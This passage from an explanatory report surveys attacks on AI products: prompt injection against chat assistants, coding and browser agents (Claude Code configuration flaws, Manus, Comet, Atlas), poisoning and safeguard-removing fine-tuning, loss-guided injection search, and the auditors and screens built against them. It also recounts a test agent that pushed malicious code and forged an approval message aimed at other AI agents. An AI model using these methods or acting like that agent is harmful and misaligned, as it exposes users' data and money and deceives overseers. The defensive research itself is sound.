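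Lockdown Mode avoids both problems by removing channels. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for organisations, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. The setting limits or turns off features including live web access, images in answers, Deep Research, connectors and file downloads. ChatGPT can still read stored copies of web pages, which sends no request outside OpenAI's network.

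A stored page may still contain a prompt injection. OpenAI acknowledges, in an explanation quoted in Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), that Lockdown Mode doesn't keep planted instructions out of the context window. Those instructions could still distort an answer, even if they couldn't send the user's data away by web request.

Lockdown Mode disables many of the features that make an agent useful, and OpenAI considers it unnecessary for most users. Administrators can choose which apps and actions remain available, but each exception may again let data leave the system. An administrator who lets ChatGPT create events in a shared calendar, for instance, could allow the kind of leak that Miggo found in Gemini.

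## Agents that run code or browse the web

The leaks from Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini each used one channel, which the vendor could then close. A coding agent can run almost any command that a developer could type, and a browser agent can click buttons on any site where its user has logged in. An instruction in a bug report can therefore cause a coding agent to run a program on the developer's computer, and an instruction on a web page can cause a browser agent to buy something.

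### What a coding agent reads

A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex works in a repository, the folder that holds a project's files and their history. It reads and edits the files and runs commands to test its changes. Much of what it reads may come from people the developer has never met.

| Input | Outsiders who may control it | How it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and documentation | The makers of any library that the team uses or reviews | The model follows instructions in the text |
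| Issues (bug reports and requests) | Anyone with an account, if the project is public | The model follows instructions in the text |
| Pull requests (proposed changes) | Anyone with an account, if the project is public | The model follows instructions, or the team accepts harmful code |
| Dependencies (packages the project needs) | The package's maker, or someone who takes over the maker's account | The package's code runs when the agent installs or uses it |
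| Project configuration files | Anyone whose change the team accepts, or whose project a developer downloads | The coding tool itself carries out the settings |

AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* demonstrates an attack that needs only source code. A developer asks an agent to check an outside library for security flaws, and instructions scattered through the library's code lead the agent to run the attacker's program. The attack worked on Claude Code with three models, including Opus 4.8, and on Codex with GPT-5.5. Both tools were in a mode where software approves most commands instead of the user. Developers can't easily avoid this risk, because security reviews are meant for code they don't yet trust.

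Willison describes a hypothetical package whose documentation tells the agent to fetch some files with a second package before running the tests. The second package steals data. The instruction looks like ordinary setup advice, and Willison doesn't see how an automatic check could catch it.

### Commands that ran before the user answered

Coding tools check permission at several points. When a developer opens a project, the tool prompts her to confirm that she trusts the folder. It prompts her again before running a command, unless she has saved a rule that allows that kind of command. In some modes, a classifier approves or blocks commands for her. A command that passes these checks often runs with the developer's full access to files and accounts.

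*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), from the security company Check Point, describes three flaws in how Claude Code made these checks. Claude Code reads some of its settings from a file in the repository so that a team can share one set-up. As a result, anyone who can change that file can also change how the tool behaves on a colleague's computer.

One of the settings defines hooks, commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments, such as tidying the code after each edit. Donenfeld and Vanunu added a hook that opened the calculator program when a session began. Claude Code showed its general prompt about trusting the folder, with a notice that it might execute files with the user's permission. When they accepted, the calculator opened without another prompt. Anthropic responded with a clearer warning.

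Check Point's researchers then found a way to make Claude Code run a command without the user's consent. A repository can list MCP servers for Claude Code and the commands that start them. Anthropic's new dialog warned about these commands, but another setting in the same repository could approve the servers in advance. The researchers' test command opened a calculator on top of the dialog before the user had answered it. Check Point reported the flaw, CVE-2025-59536, on 3 September 2025, and Anthropic fixed it on 22 September.

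The last flaw, CVE-2026-21852, exposed the developer's API key, the secret code that identifies a paying customer to Anthropic. A repository could change the address to which Claude Code sent its requests, and several requests, each containing the key, went out before the user had answered the trust question. A thief could use the key to run up charges and reach files that the developer's colleagues had stored in a shared workspace. Anthropic fixed this in December 2025 by holding all such requests until the user agrees.

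In each of these attacks, the software around the model acted on the settings, and the model didn't have to obey a planted instruction. A model that resisted every prompt injection would have been just as exposed. Donenfeld and Vanunu suggest that an attacker could slip such settings into a pull request alongside useful code, because reviewers tend to treat configuration files as harmless. Their report describes demonstrations and names no victims.

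### An alarm that came too late

Manus, a general-purpose agent that can write and run programs, also had a security check that came too late in the process. In autumn 2026 the security company Salt Labs described how it had attacked Manus through a connected Gmail account. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Manus recognised the first hidden instruction as malicious and told its owner. But the researchers noticed that Manus had already begun to follow the instruction when a separate security mechanism interrupted it.

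Salt Labs then emailed a harmless test program in an unusual encoding. While trying to decode the text, Manus ran the program on its server, and it warned the owner only afterwards. A filter that searched the email for suspicious wording would have missed the program because the encoded text was a jumble of characters. To be useful, a check had to come after the text was decoded and before the code ran. The flaw has since been fixed, and Salt Labs doesn't appear to have claimed that criminals used it.

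### People and classifiers as reviewers

Even a well-placed check depends on who makes the decision. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests they get from Claude Code. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command.

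Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action, blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less attentive than developers at their own computers. But this is unlikely to fully explain such a large gap between the testers and the classifier.

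Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. It commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's comparable mode.

Zero successes in 720 attempts is weaker evidence than it looks. By a common rule of thumb, no successes in *n* independent attempts means the true rate is probably below 3/*n*, or about 0.4% for 720. But ten runs of the same scenario are far from independent, and if they always ended the same way, the limit would be 3/72, or about 4%. The attacks were also developed against an older Claude model and not adapted to the ones in the test. Even without auto mode, the attacks succeeded against the newer Claude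 models at an average rate of only 0.09%, so nearly all the resistance in this test came from the models, and the classifier could add little.

In a separate exercise, the safety organisation Apollo Research built attacks specifically to get past the classifier. It missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

### Harm without an injected instruction

Two weeks after auto mode became the default in Claude Code, Johann Rehberger published an attack on it. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, the attack begins when a user asks Claude Code, running Opus 5, to summarise a web page. The site leads the agent to download an archive containing encoded records and a program to decode them. As Rehberger expected, Claude refuses to run the downloaded program and writes its own decoder.

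Claude's decoder is harmless, but it imports a standard Python module, and Python looks for modules in the local folder first. The archive had put a file with the same name there, so Python ran the attacker's code instead. Rehberger tried three variants five times each, and each variant succeeded three or four times. He calls the results representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive.

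Three or four successes in five runs is a small sample, but it is enough to show that the attack didn't depend on luck.

Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, first treated this as prompt injection but corrected himself after a reader objected. The model never followed a malicious instruction from the website. Willison now calls it a "confused environment" attack, because the agent did something reasonable and its surroundings made that action harmful. The distinction matters for defence, because a filter that looks for planted instructions would find none, and training a model to ignore such instructions doesn't help. The site was arguably still steering the model, since Rehberger planned for its refusal.

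In a few runs, Claude detected the malicious process and issued a command to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was as designed and, in his paraphrase, that auto mode is a convenience backed by a best-effort classifier. Rehberger and Willison recommend running such agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network.

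### Agents in build pipelines

A build pipeline is software that tests, packages and publishes a project automatically. Some teams run an agent in the pipeline to sort new issues or review pull requests, both of which strangers can write. No one is present to approve the agent's commands. If the pipeline also holds the credentials for publishing the software, an attacker who hijacks the agent may be able to reach everyone who installs the next version.

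The UK's AI Security Institute recorded an attempt of this kind in July 2026, as Willison recounts. The attacker was an AI agent running Claude Mythos 5 in a test of hacking skills with open internet access. It apparently mistook a public project on GitHub for part of its test and proposed a change containing malicious code. It then filed a bug report with a hidden instruction for any agent that sorted the project's issues, and left a forged message telling the next AI agent that the change had already been approved.

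Anyone with a GitHub account could have posted the same text. A user warned publicly that the change contained malware, and the institute says the attempts failed and, as far as it knows, caused no real-world harm. The case shows how an attacker can address a pipeline's agents directly, but it doesn't show how often those agents would comply.

### One browser agent, many accounts

Browsers stop one website's code from reading another site's pages, so a shopping site can't read a visitor's email even if her inbox is open in the next tab. A browser agent can bypass this protection even when it works as designed, because the agent reads the shopping page as text and can also open the inbox. If the text leads the agent to do so, the email service receives a request from its logged-in user.

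Before launching Comet, a browser with an AI assistant, Perplexity asked the security firm Trail of Bits to audit it. The firm reported in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) that four prompt injection techniques could extract private information from a user's Gmail account.

An attacker with access to an inbox can take over other accounts, because many services let people reset a password by email. In Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, a malicious email took control of Anthropic's browser extension after the user approved a reasonable-looking plan to read emails and help with Google Drive. That single approval covered everything the agent then did on both Google services, including sharing every file in the Drive with the attacker. The researchers also took over accounts on Slack, X and Claude's own website by reading password-reset messages.

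Zenity also made ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, order goods from Amazon. Atlas is blocked from clicking the final purchase button, but the block doesn't cover purchases made another way, so Atlas asked Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to place the order. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI acknowledged the finding but has no easy fix, because the attack relies on Atlas doing what it is designed to do, which is to read web pages and act on sites where the user has logged in.

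#### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

In July 2026 the company Manifold Security described another flaw in the same Anthropic extension. According to The Hacker News (2026), the extension starts certain tasks when the user clicks a button on Claude's website, but it doesn't check whether a person made the click. Another extension with access to that website can therefore fake the click, even if the model never reads anything hostile.

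The attacker can't choose the wording of the task because Anthropic limited such requests to nine fixed tasks after an earlier flaw. But three of these tasks read the user's Gmail, calendar, or latest Google document and its comments. By default the user has to approve the task, but it runs silently if she has switched on "Act without asking". Manifold rated the new flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10 with the approval step and 9.6 without it.

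Manifold classifies this as indirect prompt injection, which seems a poor fit because Anthropic wrote the text the model receives. The extension is better described as a confused deputy acting for another extension. The forged click doesn't by itself send the attacker any data, but an attacker who had also emailed the user could choose when Claude read the message.

The attack works only if the user has installed a malicious extension, or one that an attacker has taken over. Manifold reported it on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem, but The Hacker News unpacked the version current in mid-July and found the faulty code still there.

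### Attacks found in the wild

The attacks on products described so far in this section were all demonstrations or tests. To find out what attackers were trying on the public web, Google searched an archive that stores two to three billion public web pages a month, and published the results in April 2026. Software first searched for familiar injection phrases, Gemini then classified each match by intent, and people checked the results.

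Most of Google's initial matches were articles about prompt injection. Many of the real injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or requests that AI agents stay away. One page tried to lure agents to a second page that never finished loading. Google found only a few attempts to steal data, some commands meant to delete a user's files, and little sign of the advanced methods that researchers had published. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

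Google doesn't give the number of malicious pages, so the increase could be from a very small base. A search for familiar phrases also tends to find crude attacks and miss subtle ones, and the archive excludes most social media. The most important limitation is that the scan only counted text on pages, so it can't show whether any agent followed the instructions.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* examined two live campaigns in July 2026. One used fake documentation for a Python package, with hidden text telling agents to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. Zscaler gave an agent a payment tool with no spending limit and tested it with 26 models, using no real money. Four models made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

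The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told models to treat the fake site as the official one. No model accepted the fake when Zscaler also supplied the genuine site. When Zscaler left out the genuine site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in a test with other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given only the fake page.

Zscaler says these results demonstrate "measurable real-world impact", but they only show how models behaved in its own tests. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but in larger amounts than the site requested, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier schemes. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, states that the campaigns caused financial losses, a claim Zscaler's report doesn't support.

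*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools to target AI agents. This is evidence that they intend to attack, but not that anyone has been harmed. Large numbers of attempts can also fail. In a public challenge that Willison describes, people sent about 6,000 emails trying to get an OpenClaw agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to reveal a secret, and none succeeded.

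In the clearest report of an actual loss, *Encoded Prompt Injection* (Mehta, 2026) describes how an attacker took about $175,000 in tokens from a cryptocurrency wallet belonging to xAI's Grok on 4 May 2026. The attacker sent the wallet a digital membership token that unlocked extra abilities, then posted a message in Morse code. Bankrbot, a finance agent connected to Grok, made the transfer. The two agents were already allowed to move the money, so the attacker took it without stealing a password or breaking any encryption. Mehta's company sells security products, but his account cites a post-mortem by Bankrbot's operator.

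## Fine-tuning interfaces

A customer with access to a fine-tuning interface can change the model itself, whereas the attacker who emptied Grok's wallet had to get a message to agents that their developers had already trained. Fine-tuning interfaces create four risks. A customer may remove the safeguards on purpose or weaken them by accident. A third party may plant examples in the data that an honest customer uploads. The interface may also reveal information that helps an attacker target people who have never fine-tuned a model.

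### What the customer sends and gets back

The customer's file of prompts and desired answers can be very short. OpenAI requires at least ten examples and recommends starting with 50 good ones, according to its developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*. The customer gets back an identifier for the trained copy and uses it in requests, as with any other model. Interfaces also report the training loss, which measures how far the model's answers are from the desired ones.

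OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a variant in which the customer supplies prompts and a grader that scores answers by whatever standard the customer chooses. The platform has the model answer each prompt several times, then trains it to favour the higher-scoring answers. The customer uploads no example answers for the provider to screen, so a provider that wants to know what the customer is teaching has to examine the grader as well as the prompts.

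Providers can check a fine-tuning job before and after training. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, screens the training data first. If it finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer learns which categories of harm caused the failure. After training, Microsoft tests the model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it.

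OpenAI also tests the fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, illicit advice and instructions for self-harm. If too many answers in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category it was. Honest customers need this information to repair their training data, but attackers also learn from it what the test caught.

### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

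In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues warned that ordinary customisation could damage a model's safeguards. Pelrine and colleagues found the same thing when they tested GPT-4 that year, and researchers have been trying to explain the effect since.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained several families of models on 100 harmless examples. Before this training, the models gave unsafe answers to almost none of the harmful requests in a standard test. Afterwards, the share rose as high as 85.7%. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%, so the damage was not a general loss of knowledge.

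Their explanation is that a model learns to recognise harmful content during its original training on large amounts of text, and that safety training mainly connects this recognition to a refusal, a connection they call routing. On this account, harmless fine-tuning leaves the recognition in place but disturbs the routing, which lies close to the model's output.

To test this, the team measured how strongly an answer reacts to small changes in the weights. For a block of weights *b* and *N* pairs of prompts and target answers, they computed the Fisher matrix:

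*F*_b = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *g*ᵢ *g*ᵢᵀ

Here *g*ᵢ is the gradient of the log-probability of the *i*-th target answer, which shows how that probability changes with each weight in the block. The matrix's largest eigenvalue, which Guo and colleagues call sharpness, measures how strongly the answer probabilities respond to weight changes in the most sensitive direction. Even before safety training, refusals depended on few directions. Overall, the most sensitive direction in each block accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for science answers. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmless examples, sharpness in part of the final layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science answers.

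That rise shows where refusals became fragile, but it doesn't prove that the fragility caused the unsafe answers. Guo and colleagues found better evidence in the retrained model's internal states. Given a harmful request, the model's internal signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying started earlier and ended higher. When they copied internal states between the original and retrained models, the final layer had the largest effect on the model's tendency to refuse. A few safety examples were enough to restore refusals. Even without further training, beginning the model's answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase halved the rate of unsafe answers. Neither remedy should work so easily if fine-tuning had erased the model's ability to recognise harmful requests.

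#### Rival accounts

An older explanation is that a harmless training example may push the model's weights against what safety training did. He and colleagues (2024) found that harmless examples degrade safety when they resemble harmful ones, either in the model's internal representation or in the direction they push the weights. Guo and colleagues compared the examples most in conflict with safety training, those least in conflict and a random selection, and found that all three weakened refusals by a similar amount. Examples can therefore do damage without conflicting strongly with safety training, so a provider can't protect its models just by removing the suspicious ones.

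*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a reason why choosing updates carefully may also fail. Training on an unrelated task such as mathematics may at first barely touch the directions that safety depends on. But each update changes the model, which changes the direction of the next update, so training can drift into the sensitive directions later. A defence that compares directions only at the start would miss this drift.

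*RefusalGuard* (2026) seems to conflict with the routing account. It reports that after Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, was trained on ten harmful examples, the internal structure associated with refusing had moved and harmful requests activated it less. Guo and colleagues found that structure largely intact, but they trained on harmless data, so the two findings may both be right. Harmful examples may damage a structure that harmless ones only bypass. Both papers reject the idea that the model forgets its safety training along with everything else.

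Some ordinary business uses of fine-tuning may be riskier than others. For example, a clinic might train its assistant to answer innocent questions about drug doses that it had been refusing. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examines this kind of training, in which both the questions and the answers are harmless. The training can also lead the model to answer harmful requests that it used to refuse.

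Studies of a model's internal state require access to its weights, so these explanations rest on open models, often small ones. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, also found that fine-tuning on only harmless examples can compromise safety training. But when they compared fine-tuning attacks, success depended heavily on the model and didn't rise or fall steadily with its size, so researchers can't infer from an 8-billion-parameter model how much safety a frontier model would lose.

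### Customers who remove the safeguards

In 2024, Halawi and colleagues showed that a customer could use training data that seemed innocuous under the provider's checks to fine-tune GPT-4 to answer harmful requests. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, which FAR AI published in July 2025, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues tried to produce the most harmful model a customer could by combining fine-tuning with jailbreaking. They trained a model to give in to a particular jailbreak, instead of only showing it harmful answers, and then used the same jailbreak in their requests.

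Researchers attacked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, using Amazon's Bedrock service for the Anthropic model. OpenAI and Amazon screened the training data, but the researchers got past both screens. Google's Vertex AI did not screen the data.

Murphy and colleagues scored the results with StrongREJECT, a test of 60 forbidden requests in six categories. A language model checks whether each response is a refusal and rates how specific and convincing it is, which gives a score from 0 (useless to the requester) to 1 (maximally useful). Unlike an attack success rate, this score gives partial credit. The strongest kind of jailbreak-tuning scored close to the maximum on models from all three developers. Without fine-tuning, strong jailbreaks scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models.

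Each fine-tuning job on a commercial model cost about $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours. The attack left most of the models' abilities intact. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, three of the four OpenAI models tested did about as well as before, while GPT-4.1 mini did worse. This makes fine-tuning more useful to a criminal than many jailbreaks, which tend to lower the quality of the model's answers.

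Murphy and colleagues conclude that releasing a fine-tunable model also releases its "evil twin", which is just as capable but willing to do anything. Their measurements support the claim about willingness but don't show that the twin is as capable at harmful tasks. StrongREJECT doesn't measure whether an answer is correct or complete, so a model could score near 1 by giving clear, confident and wrong instructions. MMLU consists of ordinary exam questions. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and say there is no good public test of harmful ability, partly because such a test could be used as an instruction manual.

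The models tested are also old. The newest, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025, and the only Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, dates from March 2024, so the results can't show how a 2026 frontier model would respond to the same training. The models' age matters less for the present danger, because GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions are the only models that OpenAI's guide lists for supervised fine-tuning. That restriction also limits the harm, since an attacker who removes GPT-4.1's safeguards gets a model no more capable than GPT-4.1.

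### Poisoned customer data

An honest customer may fine-tune a model on examples that a stranger supplied. OpenAI suggests using historical and logged data, which for a support department could mean years of conversations with the public. According to Li and colleagues, research on fine-tuning attacks most commonly assumes that the attacker plants training examples. They distinguish a general drift in the model's safety behaviour from a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a request contains a trigger, which can be a word, a topic or a long template. A customer who tests a backdoored model will see it behave normally unless she happens to use the trigger.

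The attacker may not need many examples. In experiments on two small open models, Murphy and colleagues reduced the number of harmful examples in training sets of 5,000 from 100 to ten, and found that ten could still remove refusals almost entirely, though the result depended on the training settings and the kind of attack. Pelrine and colleagues had needed only 15 slanted examples to change GPT-4's answers about a politician.

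Murphy and colleagues found that backdoors, which researchers usually value for hiding an attack, can also strengthen it. GPT-4o had a StrongREJECT score of about 0.35 after training on plain harmful examples, and 0.7 or more when both the examples and the later requests included a neutral cue about style. The effect was inconsistent in the small open models, and the team can't fully explain it. Results on backdoors often fail to carry over from one model to another. Earlier work reported that one backdoor spread almost perfectly between languages in larger models, but Li and colleagues found that it didn't spread at all in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

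In all of these experiments, the attacker writes complete examples, which an outsider often can't do. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the answers in the training data. Someone who writes only the customer's side of a support conversation doesn't control those answers, because the company's staff write them. The danger is greater when a company trains on a public forum, where strangers write both the questions and the answers.

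A provider's checks may not help the company. They look for content such as hate or illicit instructions, but an outsider might want the assistant to recommend a certain product or give out a false telephone number for refunds. None of OpenAI's 13 categories obviously covers these cases. The company is better placed to notice a false number, if it reads the examples before uploading them.

### Training loss as a leak

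An attacker can also use a fine-tuning interface to improve attacks on the unmodified model. Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) did this with Google's Gemini models in *Fun-tuning*. The attacker needs only a developer account and can target anyone whose assistant uses the same model and reads a planted email or web page.

The attack relies on the training loss. For an input *x* and a desired answer made up of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the usual loss is

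loss = −Σₜ log P(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write the desired answer. It is about 4.6 if the model would write that answer with a probability of 1%, and about 0.7 at 50%. A developer watches this number to see whether training is working. An attacker can instead set the desired answer to whatever they want a victim's assistant to say, and compare the losses for different wordings of a hidden instruction. Even if every wording fails, the attacker can tell from the losses which came closest. Some providers had already stopped reporting such probabilities with ordinary answers, or reported only a few, but attackers could get similar information from the fine-tuning interface.

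The team used 40 indirect injections from PurpleLlama, a public set of security tests, and added text around each one to strengthen it. An attack counted as a success only if the model gave the attacker's answer without mentioning a trick or a conflicting instruction. As a control, they repeated the search with random numbers in place of the reported losses. The table gives the average share of the 40 injections that succeeded.

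| Model | Original injections | Search guided by random numbers | Search guided by the reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |

The control matters because nearly half of the improvement came without any leaked information. Each injection's score was the success rate of its best version, which favours any method that tries many versions. The leak itself added about 21 percentage points on each model. The attacks succeeded much less often, in roughly 10% to 20% of cases, when they tried to send users to a fake password page.

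The researchers also tested attacks developed on Gemini 1.0 Pro against the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash. Of these, 86.5% succeeded, compared with 82.5% of the attacks from the random search. The newer model was easy to attack in this test, and the leak added little to the success rate.

Gemini fine-tuning was free at the time, and all the attacks together cost less than $10. Each injection took about 15 hours for Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Labunets and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in November 2024. In early April 2025, Google restricted the training settings so that customers could no longer match a reported loss to an individual input. The team notes that such limits also make fine-tuning harder for honest developers, who rely on the same settings and reported losses. According to the paper, some other providers' settings could also have allowed such an attack, but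 the researchers tested it only on Gemini.

### The limit of checking one example at a time

Data screening usually judges each training example separately. Davies and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that this approach has a basic limit. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) build on their argument in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*.

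A screen that scores each training example for harm, and rejects the file if any score exceeds a threshold, can miss a harmful file because what a model learns depends on the whole file. If the harm comes from how the examples combine, each example can be harmless on its own and the file will pass. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the screen would also reject honest customers' files, which contain harmless examples too. A more intelligent screen would have the same trouble if it still looked at one example at a time.

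The argument does not rule out checks that consider the examples together and then examine what the model learned. Egler and colleagues built such an auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 that can read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run a safety test. It can also adapt the test based on what it reads in the data, for instance by including a possible trigger. It then gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

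The researchers tested the auditor on eight malicious fine-tunes of OpenAI models, all of which had passed the existing checks, and five harmless ones. The auditor examined each model 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows how often it flagged the malicious models when the threshold was set to allow a given rate of false alarms on the harmless ones.

| What the auditor could use | Flagged with no false alarms | Flagged with 1% false alarms |
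|---|---|---|
| Standard safety test only | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Training data, questions to both models, adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools, including data summaries and running code | 6.2% | 56.2% |

The standard test did badly because many of the models misbehaved only under conditions the test never created. Combining the data with adapted tests roughly doubled the detection rate, which supports the view that a check has to connect what the customer uploaded with what the model does.

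The best result, a 56.2% detection rate with all the tools, depends on allowing one false alarm. Each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false alarm rate means a single audit. If no false alarms are allowed, detection drops to 6.2%. Extra tools also raised the scores of some harmless models, partly because harmless training can weaken safeguards. The auditor was therefore sometimes right to worry about a model that the researchers had labelled harmless.

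Even a real false alarm rate of 1% would be a problem for a large provider. If ten of its 10,000 jobs were malicious, the auditor would catch five or six of them and wrongly flag about a hundred honest ones. The flags could help staff decide which jobs to review, but the provider couldn't sensibly block every flagged job.

### Other defences

Data screening can reduce the damage. Because Vertex AI didn't screen uploads, Murphy and colleagues could compare a file of only harmful examples with one in which they were rare. Gemini 1.5 Flash's answers were about 50 percentage points more harmful after training on the first file than on the second, but the difference was only 10 to 20 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A screen that catches openly harmful files therefore protects some models much better than others. It doesn't help an honest customer whose harmless data weaken refusals.

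Testing a model after training works better when the customer is honest. An honest customer hasn't planted a hidden trigger, so a standard set of harmful requests should show whether the model has stopped refusing them. OpenAI advises customers to run their own tests too, since its 13 categories can't cover every use.

If the tests show a problem, safety data may repair it. Guo and colleagues found that a few examples of refusals restored much of the safety behavior that fine-tuning on harmless data had weakened, and a provider could mix such examples into every customer's fine-tuning job. This defense is weaker against a determined attacker, who chooses the rest of the data and can train the model again. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune a model that has already been fine-tuned, so it would have to add safety data each time. Murphy and colleagues write that nobody has yet proved any safeguard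 robust against fine-tuning.

A provider can also change the training method. *RefusalGuard* proposes to preserve the internal structure behind refusals while the model learns its new task. Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), mainly because it is faster and cheaper. LoRA trains a small set of additional weights instead of all the existing ones. Guo and colleagues found that it also reduced the early loss of refusals, but its protection weakened as training data grew. In tests by Li and colleagues, defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stopped attacks from another, which is a reason to combine defences.

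Providers run their customers' fine-tuned models on their own servers, so they can also screen requests and answers and close accounts that produce harmful material. Egler and colleagues count this kind of moderation among the checks that judge one item at a time, and they didn't test it. Moderation lets providers see what a customer actually does with the model, but the answers of an assistant that a stranger has trained to recommend the wrong product wouldn't look harmful.

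Restricting access is the surest but bluntest way to stop malicious customers. A provider can accept only organisations it has vetted, keep its most capable models out of its fine-tuning service, or close the service altogether. Vetting customers doesn't protect them from their own mistakes or from poisoned data.

### Who still offers fine-tuning

A January 2024 policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) named OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that let customers fine-tune models or planned to. It called these services fundamentally at odds with the safety guardrails in the original models.

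OpenAI is now closing its fine-tuning service in stages. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July, it stopped accepting them from those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. They can keep using their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models.

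The fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini are due to shut down on 23 October 2026. OpenAI's guide lists only o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning. After that date, customers will be able to fine-tune and use only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini.

OpenAI's notice gives no reason for the closure. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes a company email telling developers that newer models follow instructions better, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that fewer uses require fine-tuning. The quoted email doesn't mention safety. The closure will still end this route of attack on OpenAI's own platform, apart from fine-tuned models that remain in use.

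In February 2026, Microsoft said that current customers of its Foundry platform could continue to fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini (davevoutila, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, 2026). Both models are older than GPT-4.1, and Murphy and colleagues removed the safeguards from both through OpenAI's own fine-tuning interface in a 2025 study.

Google still offered fine-tuning of Gemini through Vertex AI in May 2026, and Amazon offered it for Claude through Bedrock, according to Sawers. He doesn't say which versions customers could train. His article appeared on the blog of Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents and stands to benefit if businesses work on the software around a model instead of retraining it.

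OpenAI's decision doesn't affect open-weight models, which anyone can download. When people fine-tune these models on their own computers, no provider screens their data, tests the result or monitors how they use it.

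## Leaks and bypasses through other API features

Fine-tuning is one of many features that providers offer through an API, the interface that connects a customer's software to a model. Other features make a model easier to build into a program, for instance by fixing the format of its answers or returning them faster. Some of these let a customer shape the output by means other than the ordinary message, which can weaken refusals. Others reveal information about the model or its users.

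### Schemas, formats and pre-filled answers

A travel company that wants to copy a model's answer into a booking form needs the date in one field and the city in another. It can supply a function schema and have the model fill in the arguments, or it can require every answer to follow a fixed format. Some models also let the company pre-fill an answer by writing its opening words, which the model then continues.

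Developers train models to refuse largely on conversations in which a user asks for something harmful and the model declines in a sentence or two. A schema has no obvious place for that sentence, so the model's training to follow the format can conflict with its training to refuse. The harmful part of a request may also be spread over field descriptions, arguments and earlier messages, and a filter that inspects each piece separately may miss it. *Beyond the Prompt* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, receives its input. The customer's tool rules were in the same system block as the safety policies, and the paper suggests competition between the two as one possible explanation.

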